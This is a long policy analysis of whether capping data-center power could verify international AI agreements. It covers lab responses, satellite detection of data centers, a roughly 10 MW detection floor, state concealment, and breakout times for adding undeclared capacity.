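A lab under a power cap is unlikely to drop all its users or stop developing models. If it dropped its users, it would lose most of its income. Anthropic earned a little over two dollars in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, and that revenue helps pay for development. A lab that stopped developing models would soon lose its users to rivals. The lab would probably start by cutting free accounts and its least promising experiments, because it would lose the least by cutting them.

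A lab capped at 500 MW would have little reason to shrink its final training run. A run that averages 50 MW over a year could instead use 200 MW for three months, leaving 300 MW for everything else. A lab willing to give up all its other work could keep the run at full size until the cap had cut its power by 95%, to 50 MW. A cap meant to prevent larger training runs would therefore have to be extremely low.

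Cutting experiments would slow the lab down, though. Frontier companies spend so much on experiments because they don't yet know which ideas will work at scale. The lab that protects its final run loses more than half of its other development compute, so its next model would probably be worse or later. The delay is hard to estimate because the lab would drop its weakest ideas first.

A cap on a country's total AI power would constrain a rich lab even less. OpenAI's 1.9 GW was about 6% of the 30 GW that AI had worldwide at the end of 2025. If governments had cut that total to 15 GW, OpenAI could have kept all 1.9 GW by outbidding others, raising its share to 13%.

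### The case for limiting both

Some supporters of a power cap would reply that it should restrict inference as well. People can misuse deployed systems, and AI agents can do damage while they work. A ban on new training would still let a company run as many copies of its best existing model as its data centers could hold. If those copies do AI research, they also speed up the next round of training. Baker and colleagues design their checks with deployment in mind, as do Scher and Thiergart, who call monitoring inference critical to many policy goals.

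A developer can describe much of its training work as inference, so a rule that treats the two differently gives it a reason to do so. A cap on total power removes that incentive.

Both arguments are sound. A power cap is a reasonable tool for a government that worries about the total amount of AI work, such as the number of agents running at once, provided that the cap falls as chips improve. It is much weaker for a government that worries about a particular kind of new model, because the developer decides which work to give up to stay under the cap. That government would still need a limit on training itself, which a power cap could support only by slowing a forbidden run.

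Either way, ordinary users would bear much of the loss. If the imaginary lab served around a billion people, as OpenAI does, halving its inference would leave them with slower answers, tighter limits or higher prices. Free users would probably lose the most, because they bring in the least money. More efficient chips would gradually make up for the cut, but they would add compute far more slowly than the leading labs have been adding it. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If a law had frozen its power at the end of 2024, better chips would have given it about 1.4 times as much compute a year later, about a third of what it actually had.

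A cap would also hurt people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. The leading labs don't use most of the world's AI compute, as Epoch AI points out, and much of the rest supports other companies' services. Under a national cap, these companies would have to compete with the labs for scarce capacity. Labs that rent their computers would also be vulnerable. Anthropic warns in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply its computing and compete with it, could put their own needs first.

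A government could reduce the harm from a power cap by exempting inference for the public, or for hospitals and schools. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the exempt chips were running exempt inference, which they couldn't do from a power reading.

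## How visible data-center power is from outside

The fifth premise is that the other parties to a cap would notice a large power load even if its owner never declared it. Public evidence supports this for ordinary commercial sites above about 10 MW. The evidence is weaker for smaller sites, and there is very little evidence about large sites that a government has tried to keep secret.

### What gives a site away

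Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centers from warehouses and factories in satellite images by looking for a combination of cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators along its sides, and a nearby substation.

The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how data centers' cooling and power equipment looks from above. Cooling towers are blocks topped with large round fans. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with many small fans, which analysts can make out only in images sharper than about 30 centimeters per pixel. Gas turbines that supply a site's main power have round exhaust stacks and are larger than backup generators, which look like rows of plain containers. A big building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

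The outside signs of a data center's power capacity vary by country and company. Chinese substations are often inside a building, as are some in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates. A substation beside a data hall may also serve other customers nearby.

Large sites also need high-voltage lines. Scher and colleagues note that even publicly available satellite images show the lines running to aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which use about as much power as a large data center. They think it unlikely that any large data center now runs on buried lines, because burying them would take a long time and the digging would be visible.

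Documents can provide details that images don't show. American developers apply to local authorities for air, water and building permits, and many of these authorities post the files online. An application can include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. Utilities sometimes publish details too. In July 2024, the Memphis utility released a satellite image marked with the capacities of two substations serving SpaceXAI's Colossus 1. Baker and colleagues also list the records of companies that supply specialized data-center components as a source. Public access to these documents varies by country, and some places post no permits online.

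Satellite images can show signs that a finished building is running. Satellite cameras record each color at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves colored smudges in the image. Epoch AI used these smudges on cooling towers at Huawei's Horinger campus in August 2026 as evidence that Building 5 was operating. Heat is another sign. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal satellite images, released one of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, that shows heat from the cooling systems and substations. Someone looking at such an image couldn't tell whether the site was a mine or an AI campus.

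### From cooling fans to megawatts

Epoch AI estimates most sites' power from their cooling equipment, which its researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain calls "a very useful clue" in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The method has six steps:

1. Find the site. A news story, permit or earlier project usually gives a town or county, and analysts search images of the area. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land, found large buildings on it and matched them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.
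2. Identify the type of cooling, because towers and chillers need different formulas.
3. Count the cooling units and their fans, and measure the fans or the floor space of each unit.
4. Convert these measurements into cooling capacity, using relationships that Epoch AI derived from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
5. Convert cooling capacity into power.
6. Compare the result with permits, company statements and any known number of chips.

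The fifth step uses this formula:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Multiplying IT power by the peak PUE gives facility power. Cooling capacity is higher than IT power, because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, but lower than facility power. If a site has 140 MW of cooling and a peak PUE of 1.4, its IT power should be between 100 and 140 MW.

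At one building on Google's Omaha campus, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans. The model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit listed the towers' water flow at 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW of cooling, within 1% of the model's estimate.

Estimating computing capacity from cooling is harder. With Epoch AI's usual peak PUE of 1.2 for Google, 210 MW of cooling would suggest at least 175 MW of IT power, yet Epoch AI lists each Omaha building at 79 MW. Spare towers or computers that do no AI work might explain the gap, but an observer couldn't confirm either from above.

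Based on cooling specifications, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. In practice the model has been more accurate. Where Epoch AI had another value to compare, such as one calculated from a known number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it. This comparison slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference values. Mistaking the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. Analysts estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of its size, because they had used the cooling-tower formula on what turned out to be air-cooled condensers.

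When an image is the only evidence, inspectors have to allow for the overall error, which is within a factor of 1.4 for 80% of sites. If they estimate a site at 100 MW, the true figure is probably between about 71 and 140 MW. Under a 100 MW cap, an estimate of 120 MW would justify questions but couldn't prove a violation. Even with an estimate of 140 MW, there would be roughly a one in ten chance that the site complied, assuming errors are equally likely in both directions.

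Epoch AI launched its database of AI data centers in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for December 3 is 46%, but the 90% confidence interval is 30% to 79% because the world total is uncertain.

The compute missing from Epoch AI's data isn't necessarily hidden. Epoch mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, and it gives priority to the largest. Its coverage tripled in ten months while the world's stock of AI chips was growing fast, which suggests that much of the missing compute just hadn't been looked for yet. Intelligence agencies, with their own satellites and informants, could presumably find more.

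### Images against announcements

The Federation of American Scientists compared company statements with images at two sites, including Khazna's 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a free satellite image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed soil. In April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from less than three weeks earlier shows large stretches of bare ground where foundations had not yet been laid, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 and later moved the first phase to December 2026.

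At the other site, Colossus 1, the study used images to identify a third substation about as large as one the Memphis utility had rated at 150 MW, and inferred a similar capacity. The utility later announced it was building a substation to supply another 150 MW. The method worked because the utility had already published a figure for a nearly identical substation. In a country that publishes no such figures, analysts would have to rely on comparisons with foreign equipment.

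Photographs taken from a plane in spring 2025 also showed that SpaceXAI, then called xAI, had 35 gas turbines at a site where, according to the study, only 15 were allowed. After residents complained, the company began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12. This may be the study's most encouraging case for a power cap, because outsiders counted a site's generators, compared the count with a legal limit, and got the company to start removing the excess.

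In both cases, though, the analysts already knew where to look. According to the study, optical images are poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, because the buildings can look too generic, and are better for tracking construction than the operation of a finished site. Clouds can also block the view for long periods in some regions. The study's examples are mostly campuses of at least 50 to 100 MW, so it offers little evidence about smaller ones.

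### The 10 MW floor

The best evidence on smaller sites comes from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in Clymer's sample and missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Ten megawatts is a rough figure because the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW. The real limit could be anywhere in that range, and a larger sample might also turn up some misses above 10 MW. The four misses don't show how often the program mistakes other buildings for data centers. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 large industrial buildings, inspectors would have 1,000 false leads to check. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW floor is based on this single analysis.

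They also offer a physical explanation for the floor, which is that smaller data centers use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings:

| H100s | Power | Cooling equipment | Similar equipment elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | mostly on very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
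| 100 | 100 kW | packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings |

A data center with 10,000 H100s can fit into about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with only 3% of smaller ones, so a group of towers beside a small building is unusual. A site with 100 H100s fits into a 12-meter shipping container and has no distinctive equipment.

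The type of cooling is a less reliable clue to a site's power than this suggests. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, where each building draws well over 100 MW, uses air-cooled chillers, which Koopmanschap and Barten associate with 1 MW sites. Abilene stands out for its number of chillers. A 10 MW site cooled the same way would have at most a tenth as many, so it could be harder to recognize than one with cooling towers.

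Electricity records become less useful at about the same size. Koopmanschap and Barten say analysts would look for a high load that stays steady day and night. Data centers have this pattern, but so do smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and cold-storage warehouses. For the number of data centers alone, they cite Pilz and Heim's *Compute at Scale* (2023), which estimated with 70% confidence that the world had between 335 and 1,325 above 10 MW. It estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 were above 0.1 MW.

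The first range was probably too low even in 2023, because it missed many Chinese sites and companies' private data centers. It is certainly out of date now, since most of the 99 AI sites in Epoch AI's database opened in 2024 or later. A list of candidate sites above 10 MW would probably include several thousand, counting the 137 American cryptocurrency mines that the EIA identified and factories with similar loads. An inspectorate could manage that over a few years, given that the International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. A list of everything above 0.1 MW would be unmanageable, because it would include a large share of ordinary commercial customers.

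### More compute below the floor

The floor is a matter of heat and equipment, so it stays at about 10 MW however good the chips are. The compute that fits beneath it rises with chip efficiency. At the average density projected for the Omaha campus in 2028, 10 MW of IT power holds about 23,000 H100-equivalents. The table shows how long a 10 MW site would need for two of the training limits in the treaty proposals, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 40% of peak speed:

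| Density of | H100-equivalents on 10 MW | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, 2024 | 7,200 | 20 days | 5.6 years |
| Colossus 2, 2026 | 11,750 | 12 days | 3.4 years |
| Google Omaha, 2028 (projected) | 23,000 | 6 days | 1.7 years |

The 10 MW detection floor is adequate for the 10²⁷ FLOP limits proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre. A single site too small to notice would need most of two years to reach that limit, even with 2028 chips, and rivals working openly would have moved ahead by then. The floor is too high to enforce Al Ramiah and colleagues' ban above 10²⁵ FLOP, which such a site could break in a week. Linking sites would shorten these times roughly in proportion to the number of sites.

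Rising density also makes larger sites easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to conceal. Such a facility needed about 139 MW of IT power at the density of Colossus 1, but will need only about 44 MW at the Omaha density, which is much closer to the floor. A treaty that relies on finding clusters of a given size should therefore state that size in megawatts and accept that the chips inside will become more powerful, or expect detection to get worse each year.

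### Deliberate concealment

All of this evidence comes from owners who had no strong reason to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that other parties couldn't rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government actively concealed it. Scher and colleagues, who are somewhat more optimistic, think intelligence services can probably locate data centers down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They consider 1,000 unclear and expect that sites below 100 may be quite difficult to find. The two estimates are compatible, because intelligence services could find most sites of a given size without being sure they had found them all.

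Planes and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but a government can keep them out of its airspace. Seismic and acoustic sensors have to be near the target, so they can be used to confirm a suspected site but not to search a whole country. Baker and colleagues expect satellite and infrared images to help most when inspectors can also visit suspected sites.

Chip records put an upper limit on what could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in its data to the company that owns them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A million H100s would fill about 140 sites of 10 MW each.

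Using many small sites is risky for the cheater, however, because discovering one exposes the program. Suppose a government spread 100,000 H100s over fourteen 10 MW sites, and the other parties had only a 10% chance of finding each one by any means, including informants. If those chances were independent, the probability of finding at least one would be 77%. The true figure is lower, because a design that escapes notice once would probably do so again. But a government can't count on fourteen construction crews staying quiet, and Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblowers remain useful even when a developer splits its work among small clusters.

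Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips and their supply chain rather than relying on detecting secret data centers, because few companies make advanced chips and training can be spread across many small linked sites. They would still monitor data centers, but as secondary evidence. This weakens the case for a power cap as a way to avoid counting chips altogether. Satellite images can confirm the rough size of declared sites, but ruling out undeclared ones depends mostly on knowing where the chips went.

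### Would unusual power use prompt an inspection?

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, gives power monitoring a larger role. They expect that sending inspectors will be straightforward once someone finds a facility with unusually high power use. For example, inspectors could visit every aluminum smelter to make sure that none has become a secret data center.

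The smelter example shows that a search for "anomalously" large loads could miss a data center. A smelter is expected to use hundreds of megawatts, so a data center inside one would look normal in the records. Inspectors would have to visit every smelter, whether or not its load was unusual. This is feasible because smelters are few and huge, but it would be much harder for every type of building that uses 10 MW. The proposal needs a list of all large loads, with a declared purpose for each that inspectors could check.

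Utility records also miss on-site generation. The United States has encouraged data centers to bring their own generation, so it is becoming normal for even honest operators to be missing from the grid's records. At large sites, observers can spot the power plant instead, as with the turbines in Memphis, but they have to look in the right place. SpaceXAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2 across the state line in Mississippi, where a search limited to Tennessee would have missed them. A gas plant of 10 or 20 MW wouldn't attract attention, because such plants are common at factories and hospitals.

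A state could also refuse to hand over the data. Scher and colleagues expect electricity records to be easier to share than intelligence because the records are less sensitive. That seems right for a government that wants to prove its compliance. But Koopmanschap and Barten note that power monitoring requires the utility's cooperation, and a government that owns its utilities can withhold or alter the records. Foreign analysts would then have only images of substations and power lines, which show roughly how much power a site could draw but not whether it draws that much. Such estimates are possible in China. Epoch AI made one for Huawei's Horinger campus, although it relied partly on the company's disclosures.

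Scher and colleagues nevertheless rate power monitoring as very useful for international verification of clusters of 10,000 or more H100-equivalents. The rating is reasonable for clusters of 100,000 but looks too high for 10,000, because many ordinary sites have similar loads and a state could easily refuse monitoring.

A treaty could discourage refusal by treating missing records as grounds for an inspection. It would then need an approval rule that prevents the suspect from blocking the inspection. The draft's executive council, which begins with only the United States and China as members, approves challenge inspections, or short-notice visits to suspect sites. The council's proactive decisions require consensus. If that rule applied to inspections, either country could veto a visit to its own territory. A state outside the agreement would have no duty to admit inspectors, so the other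 parties would have to decide how to respond based only on images and informants.

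## How fast undeclared power capacity could be added

The last of the six premises is that new power capacity takes so long to build that the other parties would have time to notice and respond. Nuclear inspectors use a measure called breakout time for the same problem with uranium. For AI power, breakout time runs from the day a party decides to exceed a cap until a stated number of extra megawatts is running AI chips. The other parties can't use all of that time, because they first have to find out:

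warning time = breakout time − notice time

Within the warning time they have to check the evidence, agree that it shows a violation and do something about it.

Recent construction suggests that a party starting with an empty field would need at least ten months or so to add 100 MW of facility power. A party with a finished hall that already has power and cooling might do it in a month.

### Where the time goes

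A builder needs a building, power, cooling and installed chips. Work on the first three can overlap, so the slowest of them sets the pace:

breakout time ≈ longest of (building, power, cooling) + chip installation

Constructing the building rarely limits how fast capacity can be added. *Data Center Construction Trends 2025–2027*, by SynMax, a company that sells satellite monitoring, reviewed 138 American projects. The fastest, a Meta site, went from land clearing to the first structures in eight weeks. That pace is not typical, since Meta's 11 projects as a group were slower than the industry average.

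Installing a data center's equipment takes longer than putting up its shell. In March 2025 the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW of a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius within four months. It took 10 or 11, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The shell went up very fast, but suppliers delivered late, and in mid-December workers were still installing the chillers for the second 25 MW. SpaceXAI was faster at Colossus 2, where it had 121 chillers in place, enough for about 200 MW, about six months after land clearing began.

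Epoch AI normally assumes 150 days between a finished roof and a running data center, to cover interior work, racks and networking. Once the hall is ready, chips can be installed much faster. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 grew from 25,000 to 100,000 H100s in about three weeks in August 2024.

Getting power is usually the slowest step in adding data-center capacity. The table's waiting times for grid connections and equipment come from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Those for on-site generators come from *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025). The two-week figure for mobile turbines comes from the manufacturer GE Vernova.

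| Source of power | Wait for delivery or approval | Installation |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection, United States | 1 to 3 years, up to 7 in Northern Virginia | |
| Large transformer, North America | over 2 years on average, up to 5 | |
| Large combined-cycle gas plant | several years | about 2 years |
| Turbines derived from jet engines | 18 to 36 months | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Gas engines | 15 to 24 months | up to 10 months for larger models |
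| Fuel cells | 3 to 4 months | a few weeks |
| Rented truck-mounted turbines | none, if any are free | about 2 weeks |

Air permits for on-site generators can take a year or more, even in American states that process them quickly. A government that had decided to break an agreement would presumably skip the permits.

The waits for new equipment apply to orders placed today, and a builder can avoid them by renting, buying used machines or holding a place in the queue. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that buyers of on-site equipment now commonly pay 10% to 15% in advance to hold a place. A party planning a violation could order transformers and turbines years ahead and describe them as ordinary grid equipment, so the waits protect the other parties only if somebody monitors the orders.

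### The fastest builds so far

SpaceXAI saved time at its first Memphis site by renting generators. Utilities had told the company that a grid connection would take years. Work on the site, a former Electrolux factory, began on April 24, 2024, and mobile gas generators arrived in June. By September 2, a little over four months after work began, the site had 139 MW of IT power.

Colossus 2 started beside an existing warehouse in February 2025. SpaceXAI generated its power at an old power station across the state line in Mississippi, which allowed trailer-mounted turbines to run for up to a year without an air permit. *Colossus 1 & 2*, from the energy-project tracker Cleanview, counted 59 turbines there in mid-May 2026, with about 1.3 GW of capacity, of which about 500 MW had arrived since March. The data center had no utility power.

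For comparison, Epoch AI has dated estimates for two sites that started on cleared land, OpenAI's campus in Texas and Huawei's in Inner Mongolia. The Texas dates come from its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026).

| Site | Started from | First large block (IT power) | Later size (IT power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | old factory | 139 MW after 4 months | 278 MW after 10 months |
| Colossus 2 | warehouse | 239 MW after 8 months | 946 MW after 15 months |
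| Abilene | cleared land | 103 MW after 16 months | 824 MW after 29 months |
| Horinger | cleared land | 42 MW after 20 months | 170 MW after 34 months |

Epoch AI found in late 2025 that the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years for whole campuses. The one-year figure was SpaceXAI's projection for Colossus 2, which the company missed. The site had only about 490 MW of IT power in April 2026, more than 13 months after land clearing, and passed 1 GW of facility power by mid-June. The fastest gigawatt on record therefore took about 15 months, and that project began with an existing building.

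Very few developers have matched this. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, Cleanview's 2026 survey of data centers that plan to generate their own power, found 59 American projects with about 90 GW of planned generation. About 2 GW was running, at four projects, and three-quarters of that belonged to SpaceXAI. Another 1.2% of the planned capacity was under construction, 36% had permits, and 60% existed only as announcements or early plans. Thomas expects 2.8 to 3.2 GW to be running by the end of 2026, and 5 to 13 GW a year later.

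A determined government could remove most of the obstacles. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for one of OpenAI's Stargate campuses, and Nebius has struggled to get an air permit in New Jersey. Financing is another obstacle. An on-site plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and lenders want a signed customer first, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026). Equipment seems a smaller obstacle than it did a year ago. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site AI power. In *US Grid Constraints*, Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) add that developers got around the shortage of large turbines far more easily than many had feared. They expect on-site power to serve more than half of each year's new American data centers by 2028. If so, the shortcut that only SpaceXAI has used at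 scale will become routine, and there will be experienced crews and suppliers for it.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a more typical 100 MW data center opens 18 months after it is started if it has on-site power and 30 months after if it uses grid power. Reaching the full 100 MW takes about another year. Their estimates start from 20 American projects in Epoch AI's database, which took an average of 13 months to open with on-site power and 25 with grid power. They raised these averages because queues have grown since those projects began, Epoch AI may favor unusually fast projects, and SpaceXAI ran some turbines before it had permits.

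Those adjustments make sense for an investor, but the unadjusted 13 months is probably a better guide to breakout, since a party in a hurry would copy the fastest builders and ignore the permits. Commercial developers already have strong reasons to build quickly, so a secret builder could save little time except by skipping the paperwork. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay costs the owner of a 100 MW American site about $550 million.

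### When the others would notice

Satellites detect the first signs of construction quickly. Epoch AI gets low-resolution images of a site roughly every three days, weather permitting, and they show land clearing and new buildings. But cleared land could become a warehouse, and the cooling equipment and generators that identify a data center are installed late in construction.

At Colossus 2, an image from September 8, 2025 shows the first chillers, and the first cluster was running by October 19. At Abilene, chillers stood beside the first building in late June 2025, and the building was fully operational in late September. If the other parties waited to see cooling equipment before raising an alarm, they would have had six weeks to three months of warning, however long the whole project took.

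Public records can reveal a data center before construction starts. The newsletter article *The Factory That Changed Everything* lists filings that pointed to Colossus 1 about six months before its announcement in June 2024, which would be nearly five months before work began on the site. This is weak evidence that records would expose undeclared sites under a power cap, because whoever compiled the list knew which project to look for, and a government hiding a site wouldn't publish the land sale.

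Generators are easier to recognize but hard to count promptly. When civil rights and environmental groups sued over the Mississippi turbines in April 2026, they believed there were 33. The state regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in images from mid-May. Some of the difference comes from turbines added during those weeks, but the groups' count was behind even though they had been following the site closely.

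The Mississippi case also shows that the response can use up much of the warning time. SpaceXAI had 18 turbines there in the summer of 2025. When the groups asked a court in May 2026 for an emergency order to shut the turbines down, the site had more than three times as many, and the company replied that its data centers couldn't currently function without them. At Colossus 1, outside monitoring seems to deserve less credit than it first appeared for the removal of the extra turbines residents had complained about, because Cleanview connects the removal to the completion of the site's grid substations.

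### Three routes to extra megawatts

A party that wanted more power for AI than it had declared could build a new site, convert an existing one, or use spare capacity at a data center the other parties already know about.

Converting an existing site saves the most time on power. A cryptocurrency mine already has a grid connection and transformers, and the average American mine on the government's list is about 100 MW. The converter has to replace the machines. The cooling and some of the wiring usually have to be replaced too, because AI racks draw much more power. Old factories offer the same advantage. In *OpenAI Stargate*, Epoch AI expects OpenAI's site in Lordstown, Ohio, to use the substation that already serves a Foxconn plant there.

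Converting Bitcoin mines into data centers can take longer than planned. Core Scientific, a mining company, agreed to convert several of its sites, including one in Denton, Texas, for the cloud company CoreWeave. In late 2024 it planned to start delivering by mid-2025, and it later promised 250 MW by the end of 2025. Permits, a redesign for newer Nvidia systems and bad weather delayed the work, and at the end of October 2025 several Denton buildings still had no chillers.

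Spare capacity is the quickest source of undeclared power, because only the chips are missing. Contracted power in Texas is more than twice what the approved sites have drawn at their peaks, though some of those customers haven't finished building.

The estimates below assume that the builder already owns the land and the chips. They measure time from the builder's decision to exceed the cap, and capacity as facility power.

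For a new site, the fast 100 MW case allows five months for the shell and Epoch AI's 150 days for everything after the roof. The ten-month total is close to what the New Jersey site needed for 50 MW. The slow case is the Carnegie estimate for a grid connection, which is 30 months plus a year to reach full power. For 1 GW, the fast case adds five months to Colossus 2's 15 for the building that SpaceXAI didn't have to construct. The slow case is the top of Epoch AI's range, 3.6 years.

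Converting a 100 MW site takes four months in the fast case, as it did for Colossus 1, and 18 months in the slow case, which is a guess based on the delays at Denton. In the 1 GW case, five teams each convert two 100 MW sites, one after the other.

For spare capacity, the fast 100 MW case takes one month, which allows for the three weeks at Colossus 1 and some testing. The slow case takes the full 150 days. The 1 GW case again has five teams working on two sites each.

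Warning time assumes that the other parties notice after three months.

| Route | 100 MW: breakout | 100 MW: warning | 1 GW: breakout | 1 GW: warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New site | 10 to 42 months | 7 to 39 | 20 to 43 months | 17 to 40 |
| Conversion | 4 to 18 months | 1 to 15 | 8 to 36 months | 5 to 33 |
| Spare capacity | 1 to 5 months | 0 to 2 | 2 to 10 months | 0 to 7 |

The high-end times for new sites barely change with size because waiting for a grid connection takes up most of the time at either size. The low end for conversions at 1 GW is the least certain number in the table. Nobody has converted ten sites at once, and a shortage of electricians or chillers could easily double it. Planners who worry about cheating should still use the low ends, because a party that chose when to break the agreement would have prepared for it.

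The time other parties take to notice construction matters most for conversions. If they took six months instead of three, a fast 100 MW conversion would be finished before they knew. They would have two months left before a fast 1 GW conversion was finished, but still 14 months before a new gigawatt campus was. Inspectors could notice conversions sooner by listing every mine and large industrial connection in advance and visiting them regularly, since a conversion has to happen at a place that already has power.

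For spare capacity, the amount of warning depends on how often operators report. With yearly reports like those the European Union requires, an operator could fill 100 MW of empty halls in February and the other parties might not learn of it until the following spring. Monthly readings would give about four months of warning in the slow case but none in the fast one, where more frequent reporting can't help much because the violation takes only a month.

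The only real remedy is to limit spare capacity. If an agreement counted only the megawatts in use, a party could legally build a 1 GW campus, connect it, install the cooling and leave the halls empty. Its breakout time would drop from the value in the first row of the table to the value in the last. A cap on available power avoids this, provided that inspectors also count generators that can arrive by truck. GE Vernova has shipped more than 350 of its 35 MW mobile turbines, about 12 GW in total, and 29 of them could power a gigawatt site.

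Those truck deliveries could be traced, however, because there are few suppliers. Five manufacturers supply 94% of the on-site capacity that Thomas could match to specific equipment. Rental fleets are also small, and SpaceXAI alone accounts for about two-thirds of the order book of Solaris, its main turbine supplier. A treaty could require manufacturers and rental firms to report large deliveries, which would reveal undeclared on-site power weeks or months before it appeared in satellite images. Used equipment would be harder to track. Some developers plan to use turbines built from old Boeing 747 engines. Engines from the Air Force's retired aircraft could supply up to 40 GW by one US government estimate, although many of them may be in poor condition.

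### When chips are the bottleneck

All of these times assume that the chips are already available. At Colossus 2's density, a 1 GW site would hold about 900,000 H100-equivalents, close to the roughly one million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators would be unable to trace. A party without a hidden stock would have to buy new chips, which the suppliers would know about, or move chips out of declared data centers. Moving them would lower the power readings at those data centers, unless the operators used the electricity some other way.

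Whether chips or power run out first depends on the country. In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" because it lacked buildings with power. For American companies in that position, breakout time is mostly the time to get power, and the table applies fairly well.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues, by contrast, expect China to make only 1% to 2% as many AI chips as the United States in 2026, and judge that it has more than enough power and land to run them all. Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor in an AI chip. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's whole usable supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. A 1 GW site with the density of Huawei's Horinger campus would need about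 370,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times what that campus has after nearly three years.

So a Chinese breakout with domestic chips would probably take much longer than the table suggests, and the other parties would learn more from watching Huawei's factories than from watching China's power lines. Smuggled or stockpiled Nvidia chips would remove this delay, and the other parties couldn't detect a stockpile by counting megawatts.

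### Builders that don't wait for the grid

Most of the evidence on build speed comes from American developers who had to deal with utilities, courts and neighbors. The Chinese government can override local opposition, speed up permits and direct state companies to supply power. If it ordered a smelter to shut down, that would free hundreds of megawatts on an existing grid connection, with no new turbines for outsiders to track.

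But the available evidence doesn't show state builders moving faster. Horinger took 20 months to reach its first 42 MW and about 31 months to reach roughly 100 MW of facility power. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger's buildings take about two years on average from the start of the shell to full operation. In the United Arab Emirates, where officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI first, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical 100 MW site takes 22 months to start operating, compared with 24 in the United States. The 1.4 GW first phase of Stargate there should take about two and a half years.

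Horinger is only one site, and its pace may reflect Huawei's chip supply more than its builders' speed. Also, neither government was racing to finish before an inspector arrived. The other parties would be safer assuming that a state could match SpaceXAI's times without the legal risk. Waiting times for the American grid shouldn't enter the calculation.

### Fewer megawatts for the same compute

A breakout also needs fewer megawatts each year as chips improve. At Colossus 2's density, a 1 GW site holds 900,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI projects about the same compute for Google's Omaha campus in 2028, on 395 MW of IT power, or a little under 500 MW with cooling. With only the chips that Epoch AI expects in the last Omaha building, the same compute would need around 210 MW.

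The party would then need two conversions instead of ten. Five teams could finish them in one round instead of two, so the fast case would fall from eight months to about four, and the warning time from five months to one. Building new sites would still take perhaps a year, down from 20 months, because even a small data center needs a shell and a fit-out.

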